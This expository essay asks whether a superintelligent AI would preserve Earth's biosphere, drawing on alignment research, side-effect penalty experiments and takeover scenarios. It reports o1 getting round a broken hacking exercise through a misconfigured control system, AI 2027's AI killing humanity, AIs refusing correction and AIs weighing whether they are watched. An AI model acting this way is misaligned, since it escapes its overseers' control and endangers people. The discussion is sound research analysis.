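A formula in *All of WillPetillo's Comments + Replies* helps to show what a proof would have to establish. It is

*y* = *x*^*a* − *x*^*b*

where *x* is the AI's capability and *y* its effect on the world, with positive values being good. The exponent *a* describes how fast the power to control grows with capability, and *b* how fast the amount that needs controlling grows. At a capability of 1,000, *a* = 1 and *b* = 1.1 give about −995, while swapping the two exponents gives +995. Everything depends on which exponent is larger, and nobody has measured either.

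Evidence from elephants suggests that control can keep up as a system grows. An elephant has perhaps a hundred times as many cells as a person, and any of them could start a cancer, in which parts of the body multiply at the expense of the whole. Yet elephants seem to die of cancer less often than people do. One probable reason is that they have about 20 copies of a gene that makes damaged cells stop dividing or die. But elephants live for only about 70 years, so they don't show that this kind of control could last for millions.

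The theory is persuasive partly because it says "eventually". Any fixed yearly risk of losing the goal, however small, becomes a near certainty over unlimited time. One commenter suspects that the argument relies on this, which Petillo denies. But time is limited, since the Sun's stable phase will last only about five billion more years, and the risk could change. If it were 1 in 1,000 a year for the first century and halved in each century after that, the goal would have an 82 percent chance of lasting for ever. Finnveden and colleagues describe a similar process, in which an institution that can stay stable for a few decades uses them to learn how to last for centuries. If Petillo is right that control gets harder as the machinery grows, the risk would rise instead, though a guardian could respond by not growing.

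Even if someone proved that an aligned AI would eventually stop being aligned, the biosphere might survive, because the AI could presumably understand the proof. Another commenter compares such an AI to a villager who cares about his neighbours and would kill himself if he learned that a werewolf's bite will make him kill them all. An aligned AI might likewise shut down its self-maintaining machinery while it still cared about life. Earth would then have no sunshade, but land plants would still have one to two billion years ahead. Someone replied in the same discussion that the AI might have other goals and prefer to keep running, or might not stay aligned long enough to act. The second possibility is more troubling, because the theory is supposed to apply even to an AI that begins fully aligned.

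### One guardian or many

A single guardian still faces some selection because its own parts can compete, as cells do in a body, but it can set the rules by which they multiply. Finnveden and colleagues think that an institution with unchallenged military and economic power could also use relatively few resources to watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a comparable power or settling space beyond its reach.

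Competing AIs have no such authority over them, so a weaker form of Landry and Ellen's claim still holds. If several self-sufficient systems compete without enforceable limits, those that don't give up resources to protect life will tend to outgrow those that do. This argument requires only a lasting difference in growth, even a tiny one, and not a theorem about control.

Suppose two groups of machines share the Sun's energy, and one gives up one part in 73,000 of its supply to leave a gap for Earth's sunlight. If energy limits how many machines each group can build, and a generation lasts a year, the other group will double in size relative to the first about every 50,000 years. After a million years, the ratio between them will have grown about 900,000-fold, so a loss that looks negligible in any one year could decide which group survives.

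By the same arithmetic, the groups that spared Earth could cancel the offenders' advantage by confiscating just one in 73,000 of their machines each year. Earth is a single planet and easy to watch, so a large violation would be hard to hide. But the groups would have to agree on the rule before one of them became too strong to punish, and a fast race to build a swarm might leave only a few years for that. Enforcement would also become harder if some machines settled around other stars. News from even the nearest one would take more than four years to arrive, and a fleet could arrive soon after it.

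## Would a superintelligence that was not aiming at it leave the biosphere alone?

If superintelligent machines had no reason to bother with Earth, nobody would need to keep them off it. People who expect such machines to leave Earth alone often point to the size of the solar system. Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that had the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving Earth its share.

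### The spare-sunlight argument

In 2024 Yudkowsky answered this by comparing such an AI to Bernard Arnault, the head of the luxury goods company LVMH, who had about $170 billion. Arnault would hardly miss one part in 2.2 billion of that fortune either, which is $77, yet he would not give it to a stranger who asked. By the same reasoning, an AI that would lose very little by sparing the biosphere would still need a reason to spare it.

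Arnault does give money away. In 2019, the Arnault family and LVMH pledged €200 million to rebuild Notre-Dame after the fire. That fits the argument, because they presumably cared about Notre-Dame. Giving at random would not help Earth, because Arnault could make only about 2.2 billion gifts of $77 before running out of money, and there are far more things than that to spend $77 on.

The $77 corresponds to the least sunlight Earth could need. A more realistic gap in a Dyson swarm would take one part in 73,000 of the Sun's output, equivalent to $2.3 million of Arnault's fortune. An AI that did not care about Earth would not give up either amount of sunlight.

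Yudkowsky's argument assumes that some AI will seek as much energy as it can get, since one that was content with a few gigawatts could leave Earth's sunlight alone. He gives several reasons to expect this. If an AI escaped and lived quietly off a solar panel, its developer would consider it a failure and build another. Developers also train AIs to persist with hard problems. For example, when OpenAI tested its model o1 on a hacking exercise in 2024, the target program failed to start, so o1 found a badly configured control system, started a new copy of the target and made it print the answer. Even an AI that avoided effort might build a more ambitious one to do its work. These reasons don't show that every AI would seek to expand, but a single expanding AI could use up the Sun's light if no others stopped it.

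The argument also assumes that the expanding AI does not care at all about life on Earth. Yudkowsky defends this assumption separately, and the comparison with Arnault does not support it. If the AI cared even a little, the size of the solar system would matter a great deal, because sparing Earth would mean giving up only a small share of the available resources. An indifferent AI would need some other reason to spare it.

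### Trade

One possible reason is trade. Some people hope that the principle of comparative advantage would lead superintelligent machines to trade with humans instead of robbing them. In 1817 the economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In his example, England needs 100 hours of work to make some cloth and 120 to make some wine, while Portugal needs 90 and 80. If each makes both for itself, England works 220 hours and Portugal 170. If England makes all the cloth, Portugal makes all the wine and they swap, England works 200 hours and Portugal 160.

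*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that Ricardo's countries are free to refuse any trade that would leave them worse off than they would be on their own. If England conquered Portugal, it would still have a reason to divide the work efficiently, but it could keep all the gains. It could also take the land and let the Portuguese die. Horses never had the option of refusing to work for people. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915, but about 3 million by 1960, after cars and tractors had replaced most of them.

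*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* discusses how the case for trade can fail when people and AIs compete for something scarce, such as energy. A hectare of good wheat yields food energy at an average rate of about 3.5 kilowatts. Solar panels on the same hectare could supply about 500 kilowatts of electricity, 140 times as much. A machine that could take the field would leave it to the farmers only if their work was worth more to it than the extra electricity.

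*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* concludes that comparative advantage will make an AI trade with people who already have some way to protect their property, but that it does not itself protect them. In one of its examples, an AI would try to steal a person's resources even with a 1 in 50,000 chance of success, because it could use them so much more productively than the person could.

Ecosystems are in a weaker position than people, because a rainforest has no labour to sell and cannot bargain. Trade might save the forest if people kept secure property and spent some of their income protecting it, or if the machines needed something the forest produced.

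### Would machines need living things to keep Earth cool?

James Lovelock thought that machines would need forests to keep the planet cool. His Gaia hypothesis holds that living things and their surroundings together keep Earth habitable. Noema's *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia* describes Daisyworld, a model he used to show how this could happen without any planning. Black and white daisies grow on a planet whose star slowly brightens and dims. When the planet warms, the white daisies spread and cool it by reflecting light. When it gets too cold, the black daisies spread and warm it again.

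In *Novacene* (2019), Lovelock predicts that self-designing machines, which he calls cyborgs, will soon be far more intelligent than people. He writes in an adapted extract, *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (Nautilus, 2020), that people need not fear them because, "initially at least", the cyborgs will need the whole organic world to regulate the climate. Powell's *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says* (2019) reports Lovelock's view that neither people nor cyborgs could tolerate temperatures above about 50 °C.

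Machines can work at much higher temperatures than that. Ordinary computer chips often run at 80 °C, and NASA engineers have run silicon carbide circuits for weeks at 460 °C, the temperature on the surface of Venus. Machines in space would not depend on Earth's climate.

Even machines that wanted a cool Earth would have time to find another way to cool it. If all plants died, their remains and the soil would release enough carbon to warm Earth by perhaps a few degrees over some centuries. The full effect of losing plants' influence on rock weathering would take hundreds of thousands of years to appear. A superintelligence could build a sunshade long before then. Powell reports that Lovelock suggested the cyborgs might cover large areas of Earth with mirrors. The mirrors would cool Earth in place of the white daisies, and would take light from whatever grew beneath them.

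In Discover's *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth’s Future*, Lovelock says that cyborgs would think at least 10,000 times faster than people. To them, 100 million years would feel like a trillion, so they might not worry about the Sun overheating Earth. Lovelock also did not expect their need for living things to last. According to Powell, the cyborgs might replace plants with silicon equivalents, such as trees that bear batteries instead of fruit, and oxygen levels would plummet. "Eventually, organic Gaia will probably die," Lovelock writes. He compares people to the plants that Londoners go to see at Kew Gardens, which suggests that people might survive for a while as exhibits.

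### Keeping Earth for study

An AI might spare living things because it could learn from them. Chakrabarti (2025) makes this case in an open letter asking future AIs to spare humanity and the ecosystems that people depend on. The letter updates one that James Miller and colleagues published in 2023. Chakrabarti argues that humans are a rare example of an intelligent species that evolved, and that data about them could help an AI understand any others it meets. An AI that preserved life could also benefit from uses for it that nobody has thought of yet.

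But an AI that wants only information can scan a forest and then use the land. If Earth has eight million species and their genomes average a billion letters, one genome from each would take up about two petabytes, or about 70 large hard drives.

An AI that wanted a full record of a forest would have to leave it standing while it made one, because most species are still unknown and genomes leave out most of what happens there, including which fungi feed which trees and the songs that young birds learn from older ones. Even a perfect scan would not show how the forest would evolve. A curious AI might let it grow to find out, but it might learn more from thousands of small forests, each altered in a different way, than from one intact Amazon. Scientific interest is therefore a good reason for an AI not to destroy ecosystems in its first years, but a poor reason to preserve them for a million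 years.

In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others, an AI kills nearly everyone and keeps only a record of its victims. Robots scan their brains and store the copies "for future study or revival" (quoted in Cityview, 2026).

Chakrabarti replies that destroying the biosphere and restoring it later might take more resources than preserving it. This would persuade an AI only if it thought it might want the biosphere back. If it put the chance of that at one in a thousand, restoring the biosphere would have to take more than a thousand times as many resources as preserving it for preservation to be the better choice. The stored information might also reduce the resources needed to restore it.

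### In case somebody is watching

A cautious AI might spare Earth because it feared how others would respond if it didn't. Aliens might refuse to cooperate with an AI that had killed its makers, or the AI might be in a simulation that someone built to test it. Chakrabarti adds that another AI, one aligned with human values, could be hiding nearby.

Very small chances would be enough to matter. Suppose that preserving Earth costs a share *c* of everything the AI could ever have, and that there is a probability *p* that destroying Earth would lead some powerful observer to take away a share *L*. Preserving Earth is worthwhile if

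*p* × *L* > *c*

If *c* is one billionth and *L* is a tenth, *p* only needs to be just over one in 100 million. Even a superintelligence might find it hard to be that confident that it was not being watched.

However, some observers might want an AI to destroy the biosphere. The builders of a simulation could be looking for ruthless AIs, and aliens horrified by predation might punish an AI for maintaining it. If the stakes are the same, *p* has to be the chance of meeting an observer who punishes destruction minus the chance of meeting one who punishes preservation. Beings who had evolved themselves seem more likely to sympathise with living things, but nobody can calculate the difference. Chakrabarti suggests that any aliens already watching Earth evidently do not object to life here and might object to its removal, although if they were watching 66 million years ago, they did not stop the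 asteroid that caused a mass extinction.

Sparing Earth might also reveal little about the AI's character because it takes so few resources. Suppose every trustworthy AI spares its makers and 90 percent of ruthless ones do so for show. If an alien who initially thought the AI was equally likely to be trustworthy or ruthless found the makers alive, it would put the chance that the AI was trustworthy at only 53 percent. Finding them dead would prove that the AI was ruthless, so the AI would still have a reason to spare them. That reason would disappear if the AI could fake the evidence with fewer resources.

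How much any of this matters to an AI depends on how it makes decisions. If it considers only what its actions cause, it will care about observers only if they might find out what it did. Other AIs might treat their own choice as a guide to what similar minds will choose. Such an AI could reason that if it kills its makers, the AIs it builds may one day do the same to it. It might even cooperate with beings it could never contact, each doing what the other wants because it predicts that the other will do the same. Philosophers call this acausal trade. Redwood Research lists it as one reason AIs might keep humans alive, but cautions that the AIs might not accept such reasoning and that the other beings might have better uses for their resources.

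Most of these arguments give an AI more reason to spare people than to spare ecosystems. Aliens who wanted to know how an AI treated its makers would look for living humans, and the AI could show them a comfortable colony on an otherwise dead planet. It would have to preserve the Amazon as well only if it thought some observers cared about forests, or if it was so unsure what they wanted that it changed as little as possible.

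### Would nature outlast humanity?

Wolves and lynx now live around Chernobyl, where the Soviet government evacuated the population after the 1986 reactor accident. Radiation hindered them less than farming and hunting had. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone might therefore hope that nature would at least recover, as it could after a nuclear war.

Such a superintelligence might leave the biosphere alone at first. The AI in *AI 2027* uses biological weapons designed to kill people, which could leave most other species unharmed. Trees would start to grow in abandoned fields, but the AI's factories would need land, energy and materials. A field takes a century or more to become mature forest, but the waste heat of fast-growing industry could make Earth unlivable within decades.

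Nature could still outlast humanity in some cases. The AI might kill the people who maintained its power stations before it could replace them, and then break down. It might move all its industry into space and leave enough sunlight for Earth. Or it might value nature but see people as a threat because they could build a rival AI. Otherwise, nature would have to compete for land with the AI, which would be a stronger competitor than humans were.

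### Slight care

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that AIs might care slightly about humanity because they learn from human writing or because developers' attempts at alignment partly succeed. It compares this to people's likely attitude to a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which few would want to let die out if saving it were safe and took very few resources. Redwood Research guesses that, if misaligned AIs seized power, there would be an 85 percent chance that they had at least a small motivation to keep humans alive, and an 80 percent chance that a small motivation would be enough to stop industrial growth from killing most people. Together these give a chance of about 70 percent that the motivation exists and is enough.

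People spend more than $100 billion a year on protecting nature, or about a thousandth of the world's income. That is a million times the share of resources that Redwood Research thinks AIs would need to preserve Earth in the long run, yet people are still losing species. Slight care might still be enough in a superintelligence. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* notes that today's endangered species tend to be those that are costly for people to preserve, or that people find hard to cooperate over. A superintelligence with the resources of many stars could give up the use of one planet far more easily than a poor farmer can give up a field.

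Slight care could be too little if the AI were impatient. Redwood Research thinks that keeping people alive would mainly delay industrial growth, probably by less than a month. A patient AI would lose a tiny amount by waiting that long, but an AI that valued each year 5 percent less than the one before would lose about 0.4 percent of everything it valued, which is four million times as much as a billionth. An AI racing fiercely with others might also be unable to accept the delay. Or it might never get round to preserving Earth, just as people and organisations neglect easy tasks they care about only slightly.

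Whether caring slightly is enough also depends on how an AI values what it cares about. An AI willing to give up a millionth of its resources to have one living Earth would preserve it if that took only a billionth. But suppose an AI values each hectare of forest a thousandth as much as a hectare of computers, no matter how much of each it already has. It would convert all the forest, despite caring slightly about it, because converting each hectare gains more value than it loses.

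An AI that cares about people may still not preserve ecosystems, since it could keep people alive in shelters. Redwood Research estimates that keeping people only as digital copies might take about a trillionth of the AIs' resources, perhaps a thousand times less than preserving Earth. An AI willing to use a hundred-billionth could keep the copies but not preserve the planet. In the discussion of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a commenter suggests that an AI might upload everyone and turn the biosphere into computers. The reply is that a sufficiently stingy AI could skip even the uploading and restart humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. That would kill everyone now alive but still preserve a future for humanity, without requiring any forests to survive in the meantime.

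Care for animals could have similar results, since an AI might keep them healthy in enclosures and use the rest of the land. To preserve the Amazon, an AI has to want a living rainforest where the Amazon is now, and want it more than what it would have to give up to keep it. If Redwood Research is right about how much that is, a patient AI with no rivals would need to care only very slightly. But it would have to care about the forest itself, because concern for the people who live there could lead it to build them a shelter instead.

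## Why is a preserved biosphere hard to specify, and how small a target is it?

An AI that cared about the forest itself would still need the right idea of a forest. Someone has to state or teach that idea, and people leave out a lot when they talk about nature. *The conservation ethic in AI 2040* discusses a scenario in which 99 percent of the world becomes a conservation area, compared with about 18 percent now, and points out that the scenario uses the word "preserve" without explaining whether people live in these areas or stay out of them. An AI carrying out the plan would need to know that, and also whether people wanted to keep the species, the natural processes or something else.

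### Fragile values

Yudkowsky set out much of the thinking behind the small-target argument in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. He argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality reliably and in detail. He gives examples of minds that lack a single human value. One without boredom might find the best possible experience and repeat it until the end of time. Another might want the feeling of having helped a friend without caring whether it had helped anyone. Yudkowsky accepts that some omissions would do less harm, but thinks there is more than one value whose absence alone could ruin everything.

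A goal of preserving ecosystems could fail in the same way, though the essay isn't about them. An AI that valued everything about a rainforest except that its animals were alive might replace them with machines that looked and sounded the same. If its goal left out change, it might try to keep the forest exactly as it was forever.

Another page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, calls caring about people in the right way "a small, narrow target". One near miss it describes is an AI that gives almost equal weight to all living things and builds a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals. Although such an AI would value life, it might have no reason to keep elephants.

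Yudkowsky writes in his entry on the *Complexity of value* that an AI's goals would need to contain a large amount of information if it had to do the right thing without looking any further at humans. An AI that could study the biosphere would need less of that information in its goals. Nobody could list every fungus in the Amazon, for example, but the AI could go and look. In this respect the existing biosphere is easier to specify than an ideal future, because people can point to it, though they would still have to explain which of its features mattered.

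### Dividing one unit of land

A toy case shows what happens when a goal leaves something out. Suppose that industry gets a share *x* of the land and wild nature gets the rest, *y*, so that *x* + *y* = 1. People value the result at

√*x* + √*y*

The square roots mean that each extra hectare of either kind adds less value than the one before. The best split is half and half, which is worth 1.41. An AI that maximises √*x* alone gives all the land to industry, leaving a world worth 1.

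People might be pleased with this AI for a long time. If industry starts with 10 percent of the land, the world's value starts at 1.26. That value rises until industry has half the land and then falls, but people are worse off than at the start only once industry has more than 90 percent.

Now suppose that people value the world at √*x* × √*y*, so that neither industry nor nature is worth anything without the other. The best split is still half and half, but the AI that maximises √*x* leaves a world worth nothing. Yudkowsky's examples rest on the assumption that values combine roughly this way. This seems too strong for factories and forests in general, though it may be nearly true of farms and the soil life they depend on.

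Giving nature too little weight is a much milder error than giving it none. If the AI maximises √*x* + *w*√*y*, where *y* is the land left wild, *x* is the rest of the land and *w* is the weight on nature, it leaves a share *w*²/(1 + *w*²) of the land wild.

| Weight on nature in the AI's goal | Land left wild | Share of the best possible value, if people add the two | Share of the best possible value, if people multiply them |
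|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 95% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 77% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 71% | 2% |
| 0 | 0% | 71% | 0% |

If people add the two, halving the weight on nature loses only 5 percent of the value, so the target is fairly wide for an AI that has the right idea of nature but cares about it too little. That margin doesn't help an AI with the wrong idea, which could mistake eucalyptus plantations for forests, give them exactly the right weight, and leave no land wild. *If Anyone Builds It* makes the same distinction about human values in general, between giving an AI only some of them and giving it all of them at a low weight.

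### Whatever the goal leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a more general result about a robot whose goal mentions only some of the attributes of the world that people care about. In their model, people always prefer more of each attribute, but resources are limited, so increasing one eventually means reducing another. If the robot pursues its goal for ever and the world settles into a final state, every attribute the goal left out ends up at the lowest level it can reach.

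That is not always a disaster, as the toy case shows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also identify two conditions under which the loss has no limit. The first, which they express by requiring certain sets to be compact, is roughly that changing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than any given level of value. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. When both conditions hold, every incomplete goal eventually makes people worse off than they were at the start, whichever attributes it mentions and however the robot pursues it. The toy case does not meet the second condition because wild land cannot fall below zero, so people who add the two values lose only 29 percent.

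The paper illustrates the theorem with a system that recommends videos or articles. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content variety and community well-being, but can put only two of these into its goal. Whichever two they choose, overall value eventually falls below its starting level.

The assumption about resources is less likely to hold for ecosystems. A mangrove swamp protects the coast from storms and also shelters young fish, so an AI meant only to protect the coast might keep the fish as well. But a more capable AI has more alternatives, and if a sea wall gave slightly better protection, it would build one instead. Living things that survive because they are useful become less safe as the AI finds substitutes for them.

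The computer scientist Stuart Russell has a well-known example of an omitted variable. In *Nine Things You Should Know About AI*, a future climate conference asks an AI to stop the oceans from becoming more acidic. The delegates know the dangers of narrow goals and try to allow for them, but the chemical reaction the AI finds uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. In *AI from Superintelligence to ChatGPT*, from the magazine Works in Progress, the machine develops a catalyst to speed up the reaction.

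Losing a quarter of the oxygen would leave people at sea level with about as much as they would now have at 2,400 metres, which is lower than Bogotá. Most people would survive, but wildfires would hardly spread, so savannas and pine forests that depend on fire would become different ecosystems. A committee that checked the plan only for effects on human health might miss this.

### Goals that people can revise

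Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that changing the goal can work when an omission causes trouble. At each review, people should set the goal to the attributes that would currently add the most value per extra unit of resources. In the toy case, when industry has 10 percent of the land, a little more land adds three times as much value in industry as in nature, so √*x* is a good goal for now. The added value is equal once industry has half the land, and people should then stop the robot.

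The method needs a robot that neither wastes resources nor changes the world too quickly for people to react. The second condition is hard to meet with ecosystems because extinctions can follow the damage by centuries. People who reviewed the forest every year might see nothing wrong until it was too late. They would also have to know what to look for, and a superintelligence would know far more about the forest than they did. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) notes that an AI and the people it serves can come into conflict simply because one side has information the other lacks.

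*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares specifying an AI's goals to writing a contract. Companies rarely foresee everything that might happen, so they sometimes leave a contract incomplete on purpose and plan to renegotiate it when they know more. People could likewise leave a goal for the biosphere incomplete, provided the AI let them revise it later.

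*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) proposes building AIs that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from people's behaviour. Such an AI has a reason to let people switch it off, since they might know something it does not. It would also tend to avoid changing things when it did not know how much they mattered to people. For example, if it were unsure whether people cared about the oxygen in the atmosphere, it might ask before using any.

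Russell's proposal would make the AI more careful, but the AI would still learn about nature from people. People campaign for pandas, but the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog died out in obscurity, as *If Anyone Builds It* points out. An AI that studied what people protect might conclude that they do not want earwigs. People also behave differently once they know more, and most have never heard of the soil fungi that forests depend on.

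### Charging an AI for side effects

Instead of listing everything worth keeping, developers could tell an AI to do its task and change as little else as possible. A side-effect penalty puts this into the AI's objective:

total reward = *r* − *β* × *d*

where *r* is the reward for the task, *d* measures how far the world has moved from a baseline, and *β* sets the price of moving it. Finding the right baseline turns out to be difficult, as it is for conservationists.

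In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) tested several baselines in small simulated grid worlds. They scored each agent from 0 for bad behaviour to 1 for the best possible. In one world, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. When they penalized the agent for differences from the starting state, using either of their two better measures of change, it took the sushi off the belt so that nobody could eat it, and scored 0. An AI that used today's Earth as its starting state might likewise stop a river from changing course or one species from evolving into another.

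An obvious remedy is to penalize the agent for differences from what would have happened if it had done nothing, but this can lead the agent to undo the good it does. In another of the simulated worlds, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a conveyor belt. Under this penalty, with some measures of change, the agent rescued the vase, collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counted as a side effect. An AI that had saved the California condor from extinction could reduce its penalty in the same way by killing the condors.

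Krakovna and colleagues got better results from a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The penalty for each change applies only once, so the agent gains nothing by undoing the rescue later. The method also simulates what would follow from the action and from doing nothing, to catch delayed damage. Agents with this baseline and a suitable measure of change did well in both worlds.

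This baseline could leave a guardian unpenalized for serious damage whenever doing nothing would lead to disaster. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving along a winding road. If it did nothing, the car would crash, so it receives no penalty for spilling coffee that the crash would have spilled anyway. A superintelligence that had to keep correcting the position of Earth's sunshade would always be in a similar situation. In the distant future, doing nothing would let the oceans boil, so it might receive no penalty for cutting down a rainforest.

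The measure of change matters too. One simple measure penalizes the agent only for losing the ability to get back to the baseline. Breaking one vase is enough to lose it, so breaking a hundred adds nothing to the penalty. Similarly, an AI that had caused one extinction would have no further reason to avoid others. A better measure, relative reachability, counts how many possible states of the world the agent has put out of reach.

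### From vases to living patterns

Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed another measure, attainable utility preservation, which *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, also covers. The agent gets some extra goals, which can be random, and pays for actions that change how well it could achieve them. If it smashes a machine, it can no longer do many of the things the machine was useful for. Nobody has to tell it that the machine matters. In symbols, the reward for taking action *a* in state *s* is

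*R*(*s*, *a*) − (*λ*/*n*) × Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, nothing)|

where *R* is the reward for the task, *n* is the number of extra goals, *Q*ᵢ is how well the agent could do on goal *i* afterwards, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty.

Wainwright and Eckersley built a harder test, *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), from Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns rewards for tasks such as creating grey cells or removing red ones. Fragile patterns of green cells are in the way, and the reward does not depend on what happens to them. These patterns are a little more like an ecosystem than a vase is, because they can change by themselves and small disturbances can spread.

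In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested the method on four SafeLife tasks, using a single extra goal generated by a program. On the easiest building task, their agent did 28 percent as much damage to the green cells as an agent trained without a penalty. On a version with more green cells, it did 63 percent as much. Where new cells kept appearing at random, it did 39 percent as much damage and earned 11 percent more reward. On the task of removing red cells, it still did about three-quarters as much damage.

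An agent penalized for every difference from the starting state did less damage on two of the three tasks where the world stayed still. When the world changed, it wandered and usually got no reward. That is a bad sign for any plan to protect the biosphere, which keeps changing, by comparing it with a fixed record of its earlier state. Making Turner and colleagues' penalty much larger did not solve the problem either, because their agent eventually stopped moving.

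Reducing damage is also different from preserving something. If an AI without a penalty destroyed 1 percent of the remaining wild land each year, half would be gone after 69 years. A penalty that cut the damage to 39 percent of that rate would only delay the loss of half to 177 years.

Turner's method would also protect ecosystems less as an AI became better at rebuilding them, because it only slightly penalizes actions that the agent can easily reverse. If a superintelligence could rebuild a rainforest from stored records, burning one down would barely reduce what the AI could do later, so the penalty would be small.

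These experiments are old, and their agents were far simpler than today's. Developers now mostly give agents instructions in ordinary language, and newer tests measure whether the agents follow them. A language model can interpret "don't damage the reef" without computing which states of the world are still reachable. This removes much of the work of defining damage, but someone still has to choose the baseline, which determines whether stopping a natural disease counts as damage.

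### Does a small target mean a small chance?

Suppose preserving the biosphere has twenty requirements, such as enough oxygen, healthy soil and room for animals to migrate. If an AI has a 90 percent chance of meeting each one and the chances are independent, its chance of meeting all twenty is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent.

But independence is a strong assumption. An AI might meet all twenty requirements if it had learned what a healthy ecosystem is, and fail them all if it had learned something else. In that case, a 90 percent chance of learning the right concept would mean a 90 percent chance of complete success, and each requirement would still have a 90 percent chance of being met. The failures could also be spread out so that at least one always happens. A 90 percent chance for each requirement is therefore consistent with any overall chance from zero to 90 percent.

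The odds also improve if people notice and repair failures. If they repair nine out of ten, the chance of meeting each requirement rises from 90 to 99 percent, and the chance of meeting all twenty rises to 82 percent. People can clean up a polluted river this way, but they can't reverse an extinction. If the AI refused correction, they couldn't repair failures in any of the twenty requirements.

The smaller a target is, the more information it takes to specify. Each answer to a well-chosen yes-or-no question halves the possibilities, so 62 answers are enough to find the one arrangement of twenty watch parts that works. If only one outcome in 10³⁰⁰ preserved the biosphere, about 1,000 answers would identify it, which is as much information as a text message of 125 characters can hold. Developers train AIs on trillions of words, which include plenty of information about forests, so the difficulty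 is getting the right part of that information to govern what the AI does.

Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares the pessimists' reasoning to the creationist argument that evolution could not have produced a working protein because one is so unlikely to assemble itself by chance. Evolution keeps what works and modifies it. The proteins that let people see red and green are about 96 percent alike, so getting one from the other is much easier than making either from nothing. Developers likewise start from existing AIs and human writing, and Gyges thinks it would be hard to build an intelligent system without giving it a lot of information about human values.

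Gyges is right that the number of bad goals does not make a bad goal likely. The criticism is less fair to MIRI's whole position, which also depends on the claim that developers cannot aim well. *If Anyone Builds It* says that people could hit the target, but probably will not if they rush. Gyges's comparison to evolution is also limited, because evolution finds things that work, but what works for a parasite can be terrible for its host. Training finds goals that lead to high scores, and several different goals might do that.

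Suppose developers train an AI on records of a thousand real conservation projects. In nearly all of them, the cheapest way to keep a species alive was to protect its habitat, because nobody could afford to keep all the forest's species in tanks. An AI that valued only the survival of each listed species would make almost the same choices as one that valued living forests, and would get almost the same scores. Their behavior would differ only once the AI became powerful enough to build the tanks. Developers can reduce this risk by adding imaginary cases in which the two goals conflict, but only if they think of the conflict first.

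### Understanding a forest and wanting one

An AI could learn from human writing to understand healthy ecosystems very well, yet use that understanding only to answer questions or to find the trees worth cutting. Similarly, a poacher may understand rhinos better than most people who want to save them. Something else in the AI's training has to make it protect ecosystems.

Developers train AIs to act on what they understand, as well as to predict text, and the results are far better than chance. For example, a current model asked to protect a file usually does. This is evidence against the view that training produces goals more or less at random. It is weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which would have many options that no model had in training.

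Developers could avoid listing human values by building an AI that wants to do what people mean. *If Anyone Builds It* says this might be possible in principle and would be easier than settling every moral question in advance. But it argues that present methods probably couldn't produce such an AI, and that making one that lets people correct their mistakes is the more important problem.

Even an AI that wanted what people meant might face choices that their words did not fit. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines humans whose purpose is to serve ants. In one story, humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed them on enormous farms and release them beside the ants' nests. The ants could not have foreseen this, because they have no concept of a farm. Similarly, an AI rewarded for every species it rescued might endanger some species first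 so that it could rescue them.

In another of Conitzer's stories, the Ant Hill is sacred and nobody may alter it. Humans fill the galaxy with laboratories to protect it, and plan to steer Earth to safety as the Sun changes. The ants stay as they are, and nobody can ask whether they might have liked to live on other planets in slightly different nests. In a third story, a council tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood physics, and its members disagree. People who asked an AI to preserve wilderness would face a similar choice between freezing today's idea of wilderness and letting the AI decide what they would have meant by it on an Earth with a sunshade and no ice ages.

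### A target that a developer has written down

Anthropic's constitution for its AI model Claude relies heavily on the model's judgement. According to the company's announcement, *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), the document replaces a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some especially dangerous cases. Anthropic uses it to train its generally available models, so it is a real attempt at specification, though it was not meant for an AI that controls a planet.

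The constitution says little about nature. It asks Claude, as a newcomer to the world, to respect what it inherits and cannot replace, including in the natural world, and to take care not to break or remake things casually. It also lists the welfare of non-human beings whose interests matter morally among the many things Claude should weigh. Its firm rules forbid Claude to help with such things as weapons of mass destruction or an attempt to kill most of humanity, but none of them is specifically about ecosystems.

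This leaves most of the hard questions open. Draining a wetland after ten years of careful study would not count as casual, and a superintelligence that could rebuild the wetland might not consider it irreplaceable. Turner's penalty has the same weakness. Respect for nature can also conflict with concern for animals, for example when a lion hunts a zebra, and the constitution gives no rule for deciding between them. It also doesn't specify a baseline.

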